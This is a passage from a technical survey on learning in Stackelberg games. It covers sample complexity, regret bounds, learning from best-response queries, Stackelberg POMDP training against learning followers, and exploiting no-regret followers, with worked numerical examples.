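The floor drops below the largest possible error only if $\varepsilon$ is less than 2/3, and even then the bound may not be useful. Suppose the two-by-two game repeats with a discount factor of 0.9 and the leader's payoffs are divided by 4 to fit the permitted range. The leader chooses row 2 and the follower answers with column 2. Column 1 would give the leader 0.5 less, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5 and the floor is at least 15. The error is at most 8.75 before learning starts, so the bound is weaker than what was already known.

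The result is useful when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the floor is 0.3, and the first term falls to that level in about 50 rounds. But $\varepsilon$ can be small only if the follower's response is close to the worst one for the leader. This means that either the follower's choice hardly affects the leader, or the players' interests are nearly opposed where it does. So $\varepsilon$ cannot be small in games where the leader gains by steering the follower towards a response the leader prefers.

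The paper's one experiment has a single state, two actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8. The leader's error shrinks geometrically and stays below the bound, but a single state cannot test the difficult part of the problem, which is that the follower's choices can change between updates. After the first update, each Q-table equals the rewards plus a constant, so the follower's choices no longer change.

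In that game the follower's best response to either row is also the leader's worst column, so the leader's half of the assumption holds with $\varepsilon=0$ from the first update. The follower's half requires $\varepsilon\ge0.5$, because the follower would lose 0.5 if the leader switched rows. This puts the floor at 7.5, even though the leader's error is at most 3.9 before the algorithm starts. The proof for the leader uses only the leader's half, so a separate $\varepsilon$ for each player would give a much tighter bound here. That change would not rule out cycles like the landlord's, which Jeong and Lee acknowledge can occur.

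## How many samples the leader needs

The value-iteration results assume that the leader knows the true payoffs and transition probabilities. A leader that learns from play has only estimates of them, and near a tie even a tiny error can substantially lower its payoff.

### Staying clear of an estimated tie

In the two-by-two game from the first section, suppose the leader estimates that the follower gets 0.96 from row 1 and column 1, when the true payoff is 1. The leader then calculates that the follower is indifferent at $p=1/1.96\approx0.51$ and commits to that $p$. But the follower actually plays column 1, so the leader gets 1.51 instead of 3.51.

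More data shrinks the error but not the loss. Suppose each observation of a follower payoff carries noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the leader averages $N$ observations of each cell. Its estimate of the tie then has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt N)$ and is too high half the time. A leader that plays exactly at its estimate earns about 3.5 in one half of cases and 1.5 in the other, whatever the value of $N$. A leader that aims three standard deviations lower almost never crosses the tie:

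| Observations per cell | Margin below the estimated tie | Average payoff with the margin | Average payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 3.35 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 3.48 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

Each 0.01 of margin lowers the leader's payoff by 0.01. With a hundred times as much data, the leader can use a margin one tenth the size, which cuts the loss tenfold. The margin works because lowering $p$ makes column 2 strictly better for the follower. In some other games, the leader can't create a strict preference this way.

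### A loss that more data cannot remove

In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that picks both players' actions and sees a noisy reward for each player. This setup fits a simulator or a central controller better than a leader facing an independent follower. In the game, the follower sees the leader's action before responding, and if several responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one that is worst for the leader. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

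They proved that for any algorithm and any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player in which the algorithm does badly. With probability at least 1/3, it picks a leader action worth at least 1/2 less than the best one. The proof uses two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs in row 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, first game | $1,\ (1+\delta)/2$ | $0,\ (1-\delta)/2$ |
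| Row 1, second game | $1,\ (1-\delta)/2$ | $0,\ (1+\delta)/2$ |
| Row 2, both games | $1/2,\ 1$ | $1/2,\ 1$ |

In the first game, the follower responds to row 1 with column 1, so the leader should play row 1 and get 1. In the second, the follower responds to row 1 with column 2, so the leader should play row 2 and get 1/2. Choosing the wrong row lowers the leader's payoff by 1/2 in either game. Telling the games apart takes about $1/\delta^2$ samples, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every $\delta$. The leader cannot avoid the follower's near-tie by shifting slightly away from row 1, because the only alternative is row 2.

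Bai and colleagues therefore measure how much the leader could lose if the follower settled for slightly less than its best. Let $BR_\varepsilon(a)$ be the set of follower actions whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to $a$. The gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon=\max_a\min_{b\in BR_0(a)}u_L(a,b)-\max_a\min_{b\in BR_\varepsilon(a)}u_L(a,b).$$

In the first of the two games it is 1/2 for any $\varepsilon\ge\delta$, since row 1 might then give the leader nothing. In the running example, with mixed commitments allowed, it is only $\varepsilon/2$, because the leader can keep column 2 better for the follower by more than $\varepsilon$ by keeping $p$ below $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, which lowers its own payoff by $\varepsilon/2$.

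Their algorithm builds in a margin automatically. With $A$ leader actions and $B$ follower actions, it has three steps:

1. Sample every pair of actions about $\log(AB)/\varepsilon^2$ times and average the rewards.
2. For each leader action, keep every follower action whose estimated payoff is within $3\varepsilon/4$ of the highest.
3. Assume that the follower picks whichever of these is worst for the leader, and choose the leader action with the highest payoff on that assumption.

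If every estimate is within $\varepsilon/8$ of the truth, step 2 keeps every follower action whose value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best and discards any that falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. The leader's chosen action then has a value within $\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ of the optimum. This takes about $AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, which is 40,000 when each player has ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

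No algorithm can do much better. For every small enough gap $g$, there is a game in which a learner with fewer than a constant times $AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples loses at least $g+\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/3. But if the follower's best action always beats its second-best by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap is zero and the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The same number of samples is enough when the leader commits to a mixed strategy, but the tie-breaking convention then matters a great deal. If ties are broken against the leader, Bai and colleagues know of no way to carry out step 3 in polynomial time. If they are broken in its favour, linear programming solves the problem quickly, but the algorithm assumes that the follower picks whichever near-best action is best for the leader. In the running example, this takes the leader past the tie, to about $p=1/2+3\varepsilon/8$,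 where an exact follower plays column 1 and the leader gets about 1.5 however much data it collects. The theorem allows this because it uses a different gap for this convention, which is 2 here. A learner that relies on favourable tie-breaking can therefore do much worse than one that prepares for the unfavourable response.

Two extensions cover larger games. If rewards are linear in $d$ known features of the actions, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, regardless of the number of actions. The lower bound is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$. The learner samples only a small set of action pairs and extrapolates to the rest.

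In the other extension, each leader action puts the follower in a different Markov decision process with $S$ states and $H$ steps. The learner then needs about $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small. With ten states and ten steps, the factor $H^5S^2$ alone is ten million. The learner must estimate both players' rewards under every near-optimal follower policy, since any of them could hurt the leader, whereas ordinary exploration would learn only about the follower's best policy.

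### Markov games with myopic followers

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, let the leader's choices matter over many steps, but they assume the followers are myopic and the learner knows all the reward functions, so only the transition probabilities are unknown. There may be several followers, who play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in each state.

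Regret measures the leader's performance as its total shortfall over $K$ episodes compared with playing its best policy every time. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

The online algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it overrates whatever it has seldom tried. Let $f(s,a,b)$ be a vector of $d$ features in which the transition probabilities are linear. Working back from the last step, the algorithm estimates

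$$Q_L(s,a,b)=r_L(s,a,b)+f(s,a,b)^\top w+\beta\sqrt{f(s,a,b)^\top\Lambda^{-1}f(s,a,b)}.$$

The weights $w$ come from a regression of next-step values on the features. $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $ff^\top$ over past observations. If every combination of state and actions has its own feature, the last term is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits to that combination. In each state, the algorithm then solves a small Stackelberg game, using these $Q_L$ values as the leader's payoffs and immediate rewards as the followers' payoffs, and plays the solution.

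The regret is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors, and this bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$ of a known lower bound. For $d=H=10$, ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall falls below 1 after about ten million episodes. With several followers, even the small games can be computationally hard to solve, so the theorem assumes a subroutine that solves them.

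The offline algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and subtracts the last term instead of adding it, so it avoids policies that look good only because the dataset contains little information about them. If the dataset covers the states and actions that arise under the optimal policy, even if it covers no others, the leader's shortfall is of order $H^2\sqrt{d^3/K}$ after $K$ recorded episodes.

Zhong and colleagues use myopia in their proof to show that the followers' computed policy is an exact best response to the leader's. The learner knows the immediate rewards and the leader's current mixed strategy, so errors in the transition estimates affect the leader's expected return but not the predicted response of a myopic follower. A farsighted follower's response would also depend on estimated future values, and errors in those could lead to the wrong prediction when actions are nearly tied.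 The step that breaks the regret into separate sources of error does not need myopia.

Known rewards matter just as much, because they let this learner locate the tie in the two-by-two game at $p=1/2$ from the start. Zhong and colleagues also describe a version that first explores to estimate unknown rewards, but near-ties become a problem again when the rewards are estimated.

### Inferring a softmax follower's rewards

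A leader often sees the follower's actions but not the follower's rewards. *Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) addresses this case for a softmax follower with a known temperature $t$. Such a follower chooses better actions more often, so how often it chooses each action gives the leader information about its rewards.

The leader fits the follower's rewards by maximum likelihood. For a myopic follower, with the leader playing policy $\pi_i$ at observation $i$, it looks for the reward function $\hat r$ that maximises

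$$\sum_i\Big[\frac{\hat r(s_i,\pi_i,b_i)}{t}-\log\sum_b e^{\hat r(s_i,\pi_i,b)/t}\Big].$$

Adding a constant to all of the follower's rewards in a state leaves its choices unchanged, so the leader can recover only the differences in reward between actions. A myopic follower's response depends only on these differences.

As in the quantity-setting market, data from a single leader policy may not be enough, even if they cover every state and action. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game always plays $p=1/2$ and sees the follower choose each column half the time. The follower might have the payoffs in the table, have the opposite preferences in both rows, or be indifferent between the columns. If its preferences were reversed, the leader could play row 1 and usually get 4. Playing $p=0.25$ as well would distinguish these three cases. At $t=0.5$, the follower would then play column 2 about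 73% of the time with the original payoffs, 27% with reversed preferences, and 50% if indifferent.

Chen and colleagues combine this estimate with optimistic value iteration. For a myopic follower and rewards and transitions linear in $d$ features, the leader's regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}+\Big(1+\frac Mt\Big)H^2d\sqrt K+e^{4M/t}\Big(1+\frac Mt\Big)^3H^2d^2\log K,$$

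where $M$ limits how far the soft Q-value of any action can be from the soft value of its state. The first term matches the bound for known rewards. The last grows slowly with $K$, but its constant can be enormous. With $M=1$, the exponential is about 55 at $t=1$ and more than $10^{17}$ at $t=0.1$. A version that is easier to compute has an exponential factor in front of $\sqrt K$ too.

A follower at low temperature rarely chooses an inferior action, so the leader gets little information about how inferior it is. At $p=0.25$, the follower plays column 1 about 0.7% of the time if $t=0.1$, and practically never if $t=0.01$. The leader could learn more in this game by moving $p$ closer to the point where the follower is indifferent between its actions, so the exponential may overstate the difficulty.

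A farsighted follower is harder to learn about because its choices depend on what it expects later. The leader therefore has to estimate the follower's rewards and the transition probabilities together. Adding a constant to every reward in one state now changes how much the follower wants to reach that state. To fix this constant, Chen and colleagues assume that the leader has extra information, for example that the follower's rewards average 0.5 over its actions. Their offline bound for this case contains a factor that grows exponentially with $H/t$.

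### Followers that know the rewards

An expert follower can make the leader's learning faster or far slower. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower that knows the reward function, sees the leader's action and always responds optimally. Both players receive the same reward, so these are not general-sum games in the usual sense, but the leader still has to learn through the follower's responses.

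In their hardest example, the leader chooses a vector $a$ of length at most 1, and the follower chooses a number $b$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$(1-b)\,(w\cdot a)+b\,(1-\Delta),$$

where $w$ is an unknown direction. The follower picks $b=1$ whenever $w\cdot a<1-\Delta$, and the reward is then $1-\Delta$ whatever the leader did. Only an action that points almost exactly along $w$ gives any sign of where $w$ is. With $d$ features, bringing the average shortfall down to $\varepsilon$ takes at least about $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$ rounds. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is ten thousand rounds when $d=10$ and a billion when $d=20$. If the leader could set $b=0$ itself, every round would be informative and the problem would be easy. Zhao and colleagues call this the curse of expertise and compare it to human drivers who always swerve in time, so that a self-driving car never finds out that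 its lane changes are dangerous.

The opposite happens if the reward is $w\cdot(a+b)$ and both players choose vectors of length 1. The follower then plays $w$, and the leader only has to copy it. When the leader sees the follower's actions with noise, regret grows like $\log^2T$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $\sqrt T$ when it cannot see them.

Optimism can also slow learning. Zhao and colleagues construct a game in which one leader action, the zero vector, makes the follower reveal $w$ in a single round. An optimistic leader never tries it, because under every possible $w$ it earns less than the best reward the leader still thinks possible from another action.

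*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower that knows the leader's rewards can also mislead the leader when their interests differ. Suppose row 2 always gives each player 2. In row 1, the follower's best response gives the leader 3 and the follower 1, and its other response gives both players 0. If the follower always best-responds, the leader learns to play row 1. But if the follower chooses the other response whenever the leader tries row 1, a leader that learns only from its own rewards settles on row 2. Compared with best-responding, the follower gets 1 less in each early round when the leader tries row 1, and 1 more in every round after the leader settles on row 2.

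### Learning from best responses alone

Some leaders do not see the follower's rewards but can observe an exact best response to any commitment they try. In the two-by-two game, such a leader can find the tie by binary search. The follower plays column 2 at $p=0$ and column 1 at $p=1$, and each further query halves the interval that contains the tie. After ten halvings the interval is less than 0.001 wide, and the leader can commit to its lower end and get more than 3.499. With noisy rewards, a similar margin took a million observations of each cell.

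The leader can also distinguish the two games on which every algorithm fails in the noisy setting with a single query, because the follower's best response to row 1 identifies the game. Bai and colleagues note that neither kind of feedback is stronger in general. A best response reveals which action the follower prefers but not by how much, while noisy rewards give an estimate of the difference but can leave unclear which action is preferred.

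With more actions, the leader's mixed strategies divide into regions, one for each follower response, and the leader has to find the flat boundaries between them. Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala gave the first algorithm in 2009. It finds one point on a boundary by binary search, then searches along several short lines near that point to find the boundary's direction. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with both the number of leader actions and the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs.

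Binghui Peng and colleagues improved on this in 2019. The number of queries their algorithm needs is polynomial in the number of bits, and polynomial in one player's number of actions if the other's is fixed. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when both players' numbers of actions increase. Part of the difficulty is that a region can have many corners, any of which might be the best commitment. With ten actions per player, the general upper limit is 184,756 corners per region.

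Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found that this algorithm depends on assumptions a leader could rarely check. It needs every non-empty region to have a minimum volume and an indifferent follower to break ties in the algorithm's favor. It can also draw a random starting point so close to a boundary that a binary search may take exponentially many queries.

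Bacchiocchi and colleagues keep the same general query count without these assumptions. Their algorithm limits the number of digits in each strategy it tries. This keeps the searches short but creates some risk that the algorithm doesn't finish, so they balance the two. Because the follower is indifferent at a corner of a region, the algorithm queries a point slightly inside the region and infers the response at the corner from that.

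More recent work relaxes the assumption of one fixed follower who responds perfectly. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) extends the query method to responses that are only approximately best. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* studies regret with several followers who have private types, and is by its own account the first work to do so. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), a single follower's type is drawn at random each round, and the leader knows neither the probabilities nor any type's payoffs. Each type has its own ties, and the leader can learn about a type only in rounds when it is drawn.

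### Assumptions side by side

The guarantees below omit constants and logarithmic factors. In the last row, the leader already knows its own payoffs.

| Result | What the learner observes | Follower | Size of game | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Noisy rewards of both players, for any actions it picks | Exact; sees the leader's action | One step, $A\times B$ actions | Within $\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ after $AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
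| Zhong and colleagues | States and actions; all rewards known in advance | Exact and myopic; one or several | $H$ steps, $d$ features | Regret $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | States, actions and the leader's own rewards | Softmax with known temperature; myopic for this bound | $H$ steps, $d$ features | Regret of order $\sqrt K$, plus a term exponential in $1/t$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | Noisy shared reward and the follower's action | Exact; knows the reward and shares the leader's interests | One step, $d$ features | Regret from $\log^2T$ to at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$, depending on the game |
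| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Best response to any commitment it tries | Exact; breaks ties in the leader's favour | One step, $A\times B$ actions | Optimal commitment; queries polynomial in payoff bits if $A$ or $B$ is fixed |

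## Training the leader against a follower that learns

The query algorithms in the previous section assume an exact best response to each commitment. In larger games that response has to be computed, usually by training a follower against the leader's current policy until the follower stops improving. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) shows when a leader can learn against such a follower with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method makes the follower's training part of the leader's environment, so it needs neither second derivatives nor a smoothed response.

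### Follower oracles

A follower oracle is a procedure that returns the follower's best response to any leader policy it is given. With several followers, it returns an equilibrium of the game they play among themselves, or a probability distribution over such equilibria. If $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ is the response to a leader policy with parameters $\theta$, the leader solves

$$\max_\theta J_L\big(\theta,\mathcal{E}(\theta)\big).$$

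The oracle also determines what an indifferent follower does, so this definition needs no separate rule for ties. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) applies the same definition to economic policy-making.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes begin with a lemma. The best policy in a leader's training set-up is a Stackelberg solution if the set-up meets two conditions:

1. It computes the follower's response to each leader policy.
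2. It scores each leader policy against that response.

The proof takes one line, since the leader's score is then exactly $J_L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(\theta))$. The lemma is still useful for spotting set-ups that lack this guarantee. A well-known tax-design system breaks the first condition by updating the planner before the taxpayers have converged. A method by Jan Balaguer and colleagues appears to break the second, because it counts the leader's rewards while the followers are still learning.

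### Moving the follower's training into the episode

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy. To get that guarantee, Gerstgrasser and Parkes allow the oracle to access the leader's policy only through queries, each of which returns what the leader would do after a given observation. A follower that trains by playing against the leader satisfies this restriction because it sees only the leader's actions, whereas a procedure that reads the weights of the leader's network violates it.

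Each of the leader's training episodes then has two phases:

1. In the response phase, the leader receives the oracle's queries as observations and answers them with actions. It earns no reward. At the end, the oracle fixes the follower's policy.
2. In the scored phase, the leader plays the original game once against that follower and collects its usual rewards.

The main theorem is that this combined task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The hidden part contains the follower's current policy and whatever the oracle has recorded so far. The next state depends only on the current state and the leader's latest action, so the follower's learning becomes part of the environment's dynamics.

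Gianluca Brero and colleagues had already introduced this construction, the Stackelberg POMDP, for followers that learn by playing the game itself. Gerstgrasser and Parkes extended it to any procedure that works by queries. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, a work whose October 2026 version merges the two approaches, show how the leader's gradient divides between the phases. If $R$ is the leader's total reward in the scored phase, then

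$$\nabla F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{\text{moves}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{\text{answers}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\Big],$$

where $o$ is what the leader observes and $a$ is its action. The first term is the partial gradient, and the second is the reaction term. Ordinary policy gradient supplies both, because it credits each answer in the response phase with the reward that the follower's response later brings.

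Their example is the two-by-two game from the first section, with 2 subtracted from the leader's payoffs. The follower asks once which row the leader would play and picks the column with the same number. The leader then draws a new row to play. If it plays row 1 with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $1+p+2(1-p)=3-p$. The scored phase contributes 1 to the gradient and the leader's answer contributes −2, so a leader that learns only from the scored phase moves the wrong way from every $p$ between 0 and 1. In 25 training runs of 64,000 episodes, leaders that learned from both phases ended up playing row 2 about 99% of the time and earning 2.99. Leaders that learned only from the scored phase played it about 1% of the time and earned 2.01.

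The theorem covers only the follower that the oracle returns. A single answer cannot reveal a probability, so this leader gains nothing by randomising and settles for 3 instead of 3.5. If the follower asks several times and matches the more frequent row, the leader can recover some of the difference:

| Queries | Best probability of row 1 | Leader's payoff against this follower | Same commitment against an exact follower |
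|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 3.04 | 3.09 |
| 101 | 0.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Exact response | 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

A long response phase makes learning harder because the leader must answer many queries before it receives any reward. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore train with a critic that takes the follower's internal state as input. The leader's policy does not receive this state and can be used without the critic.

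### Threats that the leader never carries out

It might seem simpler to skip the response phase, recompute the follower's best response after every update and train the leader on the game alone. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that Q-learning and policy gradient can then fail to find the leader's best policy. Their example is a repeated game in which each player remembers only the other's last action:

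| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

The leader does best with tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the follower's last action. The follower then always cooperates, and the leader gets 0 in every round. If the leader reacts to the follower's last action in any other deterministic way, the follower always defects.

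Tit-for-tat works because the leader would punish a defection. But a leader that plays tit-for-tat never sees the follower defect, so it gets no evidence that the threat is worth keeping. It sees defections only while playing some other policy, when the follower will defect again whatever the leader does next. In those rounds the leader gets −2 by cooperating and −3 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate after a defection, which removes the threat.

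The response phase supplies the missing experience. The follower asks what the leader would do after a defection, and the answer affects the whole game that follows. If the leader otherwise cooperates, its total reward over ten rounds is 0 when it promises to defect in response and −20 when it promises to cooperate.

### A follower trained in advance

Training a new follower in every episode is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead use meta-learning to train one follower beforehand to respond to any leader. The follower's policy takes as input its normal observation and a context that describes the leader. The context is the leader's responses to a fixed list of queries.

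The follower first trains against a different random leader policy in each episode, until it has learned to use the context. The follower's policy is then frozen, and the leader trains against it in two-phase episodes whose response phase is only as long as the list of queries.

The test used twelve symmetric two-by-two games, each repeated for ten rounds. Both players remember the previous round, so a deterministic leader's strategy consists of five actions, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The leader came close to its theoretical best payoff in all twelve games within about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. When followers learned from scratch by Q-learning, as in Brero and colleagues' method, no leader converged before about 500,000 steps, and leaders in most of the harder games were still far from the optimum after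 two million.

Balaguer and colleagues reported similar payoffs on the same games after 1.28 billion steps. They published no learning curves, so their method may have converged much earlier, and the 25,000-fold reduction in steps is an upper limit.

A harder test used the video game *Space Invaders*, with one player selling ammunition to another. A hit is worth ten times as much to the buyer as to the seller, so both can gain from trade, and the price decides how they share the gain. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained 25 leaders in each role:

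| Leader | Average price per bullet | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.66 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
| Buyer | 0.24 | 1.17 | 2.43 |

Whoever led got the larger share. But all the leaders in a given role faced the same pre-trained follower, so the 25 runs do not show how much the result depends on that follower. A short list of queries also cannot describe every leader policy, and it works better for a leader that posts five prices than for one whose advantage comes from randomising.

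### What happens when the conditions fail

Both papers tested what happens when a training set-up violates one of the framework's requirements.

The leader has to use the same policy when it answers the follower's queries and when it plays the scored rounds. In a five-round prisoner's dilemma, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let some leaders see which phase they were in. Those leaders used their answers to get the follower to cooperate, then defected in every scored round. They earned 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for leaders that could not tell the phases apart. The higher payoff does not show what the leader could earn by commitment, because the follower was responding to a policy that the leader never played in the scored rounds. Even a step counter among the leader's observations can reveal the phase.

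The leader's rewards must also be counted only after the follower has responded. In one coordination game, the leader gets 2 and the follower 0.001 if both choose A, while the leader gets 1 and the follower 2 if both choose B. The follower had ten episodes of Q-learning to respond, and it learned to choose A slowly because A gave it so little. When only the final game counted, all 25 leaders achieved the payoff of 2. When rewards from the follower's learning period counted as well, only 5 did, and none did if the leader also lost 5 whenever the players failed to coordinate. Counting those rewards is reasonable if the leader cares about the learning period, as a designer of rules for people might, but the leader is then solving a different problem.

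Finally, the follower should start learning from scratch for each leader policy. Keeping its Q-table from one leader update to the next saves time, but in a similar coordination game it could leave both players stuck on the follower's preferred choice. Two-timescale methods such as that of Das and colleagues carry the follower's parameters forward and rely on the leader changing slowly to keep the follower's response up to date.

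### Perturbing the whole policy

A leader can also avoid the problem of unseen threats by judging whole policies instead of single actions. Evolution strategies do this by adding random noise to all of the leader's parameters, letting the follower respond, and recording the total payoff. With $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ the size of the perturbation, the leader follows

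$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

This is the exact gradient of a smoothed objective, the average of $F$ over the perturbed policies. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's payoffs or parameters, but the follower must have time to respond. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes hid the queries from the leader in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reinforcement learning failed at every learning rate they tried, while evolution strategies succeeded.

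The method of Loftin and colleagues, described earlier, also perturbs the leader's strategy, but its theory assumes a smooth response. Averaging over perturbations gives a usable slope even where $F$ jumps. In the two-by-two game the smoothed objective is

$$1+p+2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{1/2-p}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, as long as the perturbed values of $p$ stay between 0 and 1. With $\sigma=0.05$ it peaks at $p=0.38$, which earns 3.38 against an exact follower. With $\sigma=0.01$ it peaks at 0.47, which earns 3.47. Smoothing the follower's response with an entropy bonus had a similar effect, but here the follower stays exact and only the leader's experiments are blurred. The second peak remains too. With $\sigma=0.05$, a leader that starts above $p=0.62$ still climbs to row 1 and a payoff of 2.

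This approach needs many trials because each perturbation yields only one number for the whole policy, however many parameters it has, and the follower must respond again every time. Balaguer and colleagues used a method of this kind, which took 1.28 billion steps.

### Followers with no regret

In all these methods, the follower finishes responding before the leader's payoff counts. But in many markets and repeated games, both sides earn payoffs from the first round, nobody announces a commitment, and the follower learns only from how well each action has done.

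Suppose the players repeat a matrix game for $T$ rounds, with the leader playing $a_t$ and the follower $b_t$ in round $t$. The follower's regret is the extra payoff it would have had from the best single action:

$$\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_F(a_t,b)-u_F(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

A learner is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret goes to zero. Several standard algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions that have had high payoffs.

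*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the leader can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to its strong Stackelberg value against any no-regret follower. The proof assumes that each follower action is strictly better than any given mixture of the others against at least one leader action. The leader plays one mixed strategy throughout, shifted slightly from the optimum so that the response it wants is strictly best. Each time the follower chooses another action, its expected regret rises by at least a fixed amount, so it can do so only rarely.

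In the two-by-two game, let the leader play $p=1/2-m$. Column 1 then costs the follower $2m$ per round. If its total regret is $G$, it plays column 1 in at most about $G/(2m)$ rounds, each of which costs the leader 2. The leader's average payoff is therefore at least about

$$3.5-m-\frac{G}{mT}.$$

With a million rounds and a regret of 1,000, the best margin is about 0.03, which guarantees the leader 3.44. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for followers with private information, under mild conditions.

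The leader's guarantee weakens when there is more than one follower. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret followers in which the leader gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value, defined there with the followers playing a Nash equilibrium. The leader can still secure the value it would have if the followers played a correlated equilibrium.

### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

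Deng and colleagues also asked whether the leader can do better by changing its strategy over time. It cannot if the payoffs sum to a constant or if the follower has only two actions, so the leader cannot do better than 3.5 in the two-by-two game. If the follower has three actions, whether changing strategy helps depends on how the follower learns.

Many no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means that they almost never play an action whose total past payoff is well below that of another. Deng and colleagues constructed the following game, shown here with 0.1 in place of a payoff that shrinks as $T$ grows:

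| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play bottom against right. But if it plays bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers middle, and the best fixed commitment is worth 0. Suppose the leader instead plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for another 500, against a follower that always picks the column with the highest total so far:

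| After round | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | Follower's choice until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right |

During the last 450 rounds, middle is the best response to the leader's play, but the follower avoids it because it did poorly in the first half. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, so it averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. If the payoff of 0.1 is made smaller, the average gets closer to 1.

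The follower ends with a total of 0, as much as any single column would have earned, so it has no regret. It has simply done badly on a particular set of rounds. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by asking what the follower would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another:

$$\max_{\psi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_F(a_t,\psi(b_t))-u_F(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $\psi$ assigns a replacement to each action. Replacing right with middle would have earned this follower another 450. Deng and colleagues proved that if swap regret also grows more slowly than $T$, the leader's average cannot exceed its Stackelberg value in the long run. Among the rounds in which such a follower plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the leader's average behaviour, so each group of rounds is worth no more to the leader than a commitment.

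The best way to exploit a mean-based follower is harder to find. Deng and colleagues reduced the task to steering a point through a space where each coordinate is the running total for one follower action. They left that problem open.

### Learning the game from a learning follower

A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs must learn its best commitment during play. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures the leader's success by Stackelberg regret, which is how far the leader's payoff falls short of its Stackelberg value. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that any algorithm based on best-response queries also works against a no-regret follower, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of queries. If the follower judges actions by their results over all past rounds, the leader may have to play each new commitment for a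 very long time before the follower responds to it. If each query doubles the total number of rounds, 20 queries take about a million rounds.

The same paper gives a game with $M$ actions in which the leader needs at least exponentially many rounds in $M$ against some mean-based followers, but only polynomially many against any follower with no swap regret. Followers with no swap regret can therefore be easier to learn about, even though they are the hardest to exploit.

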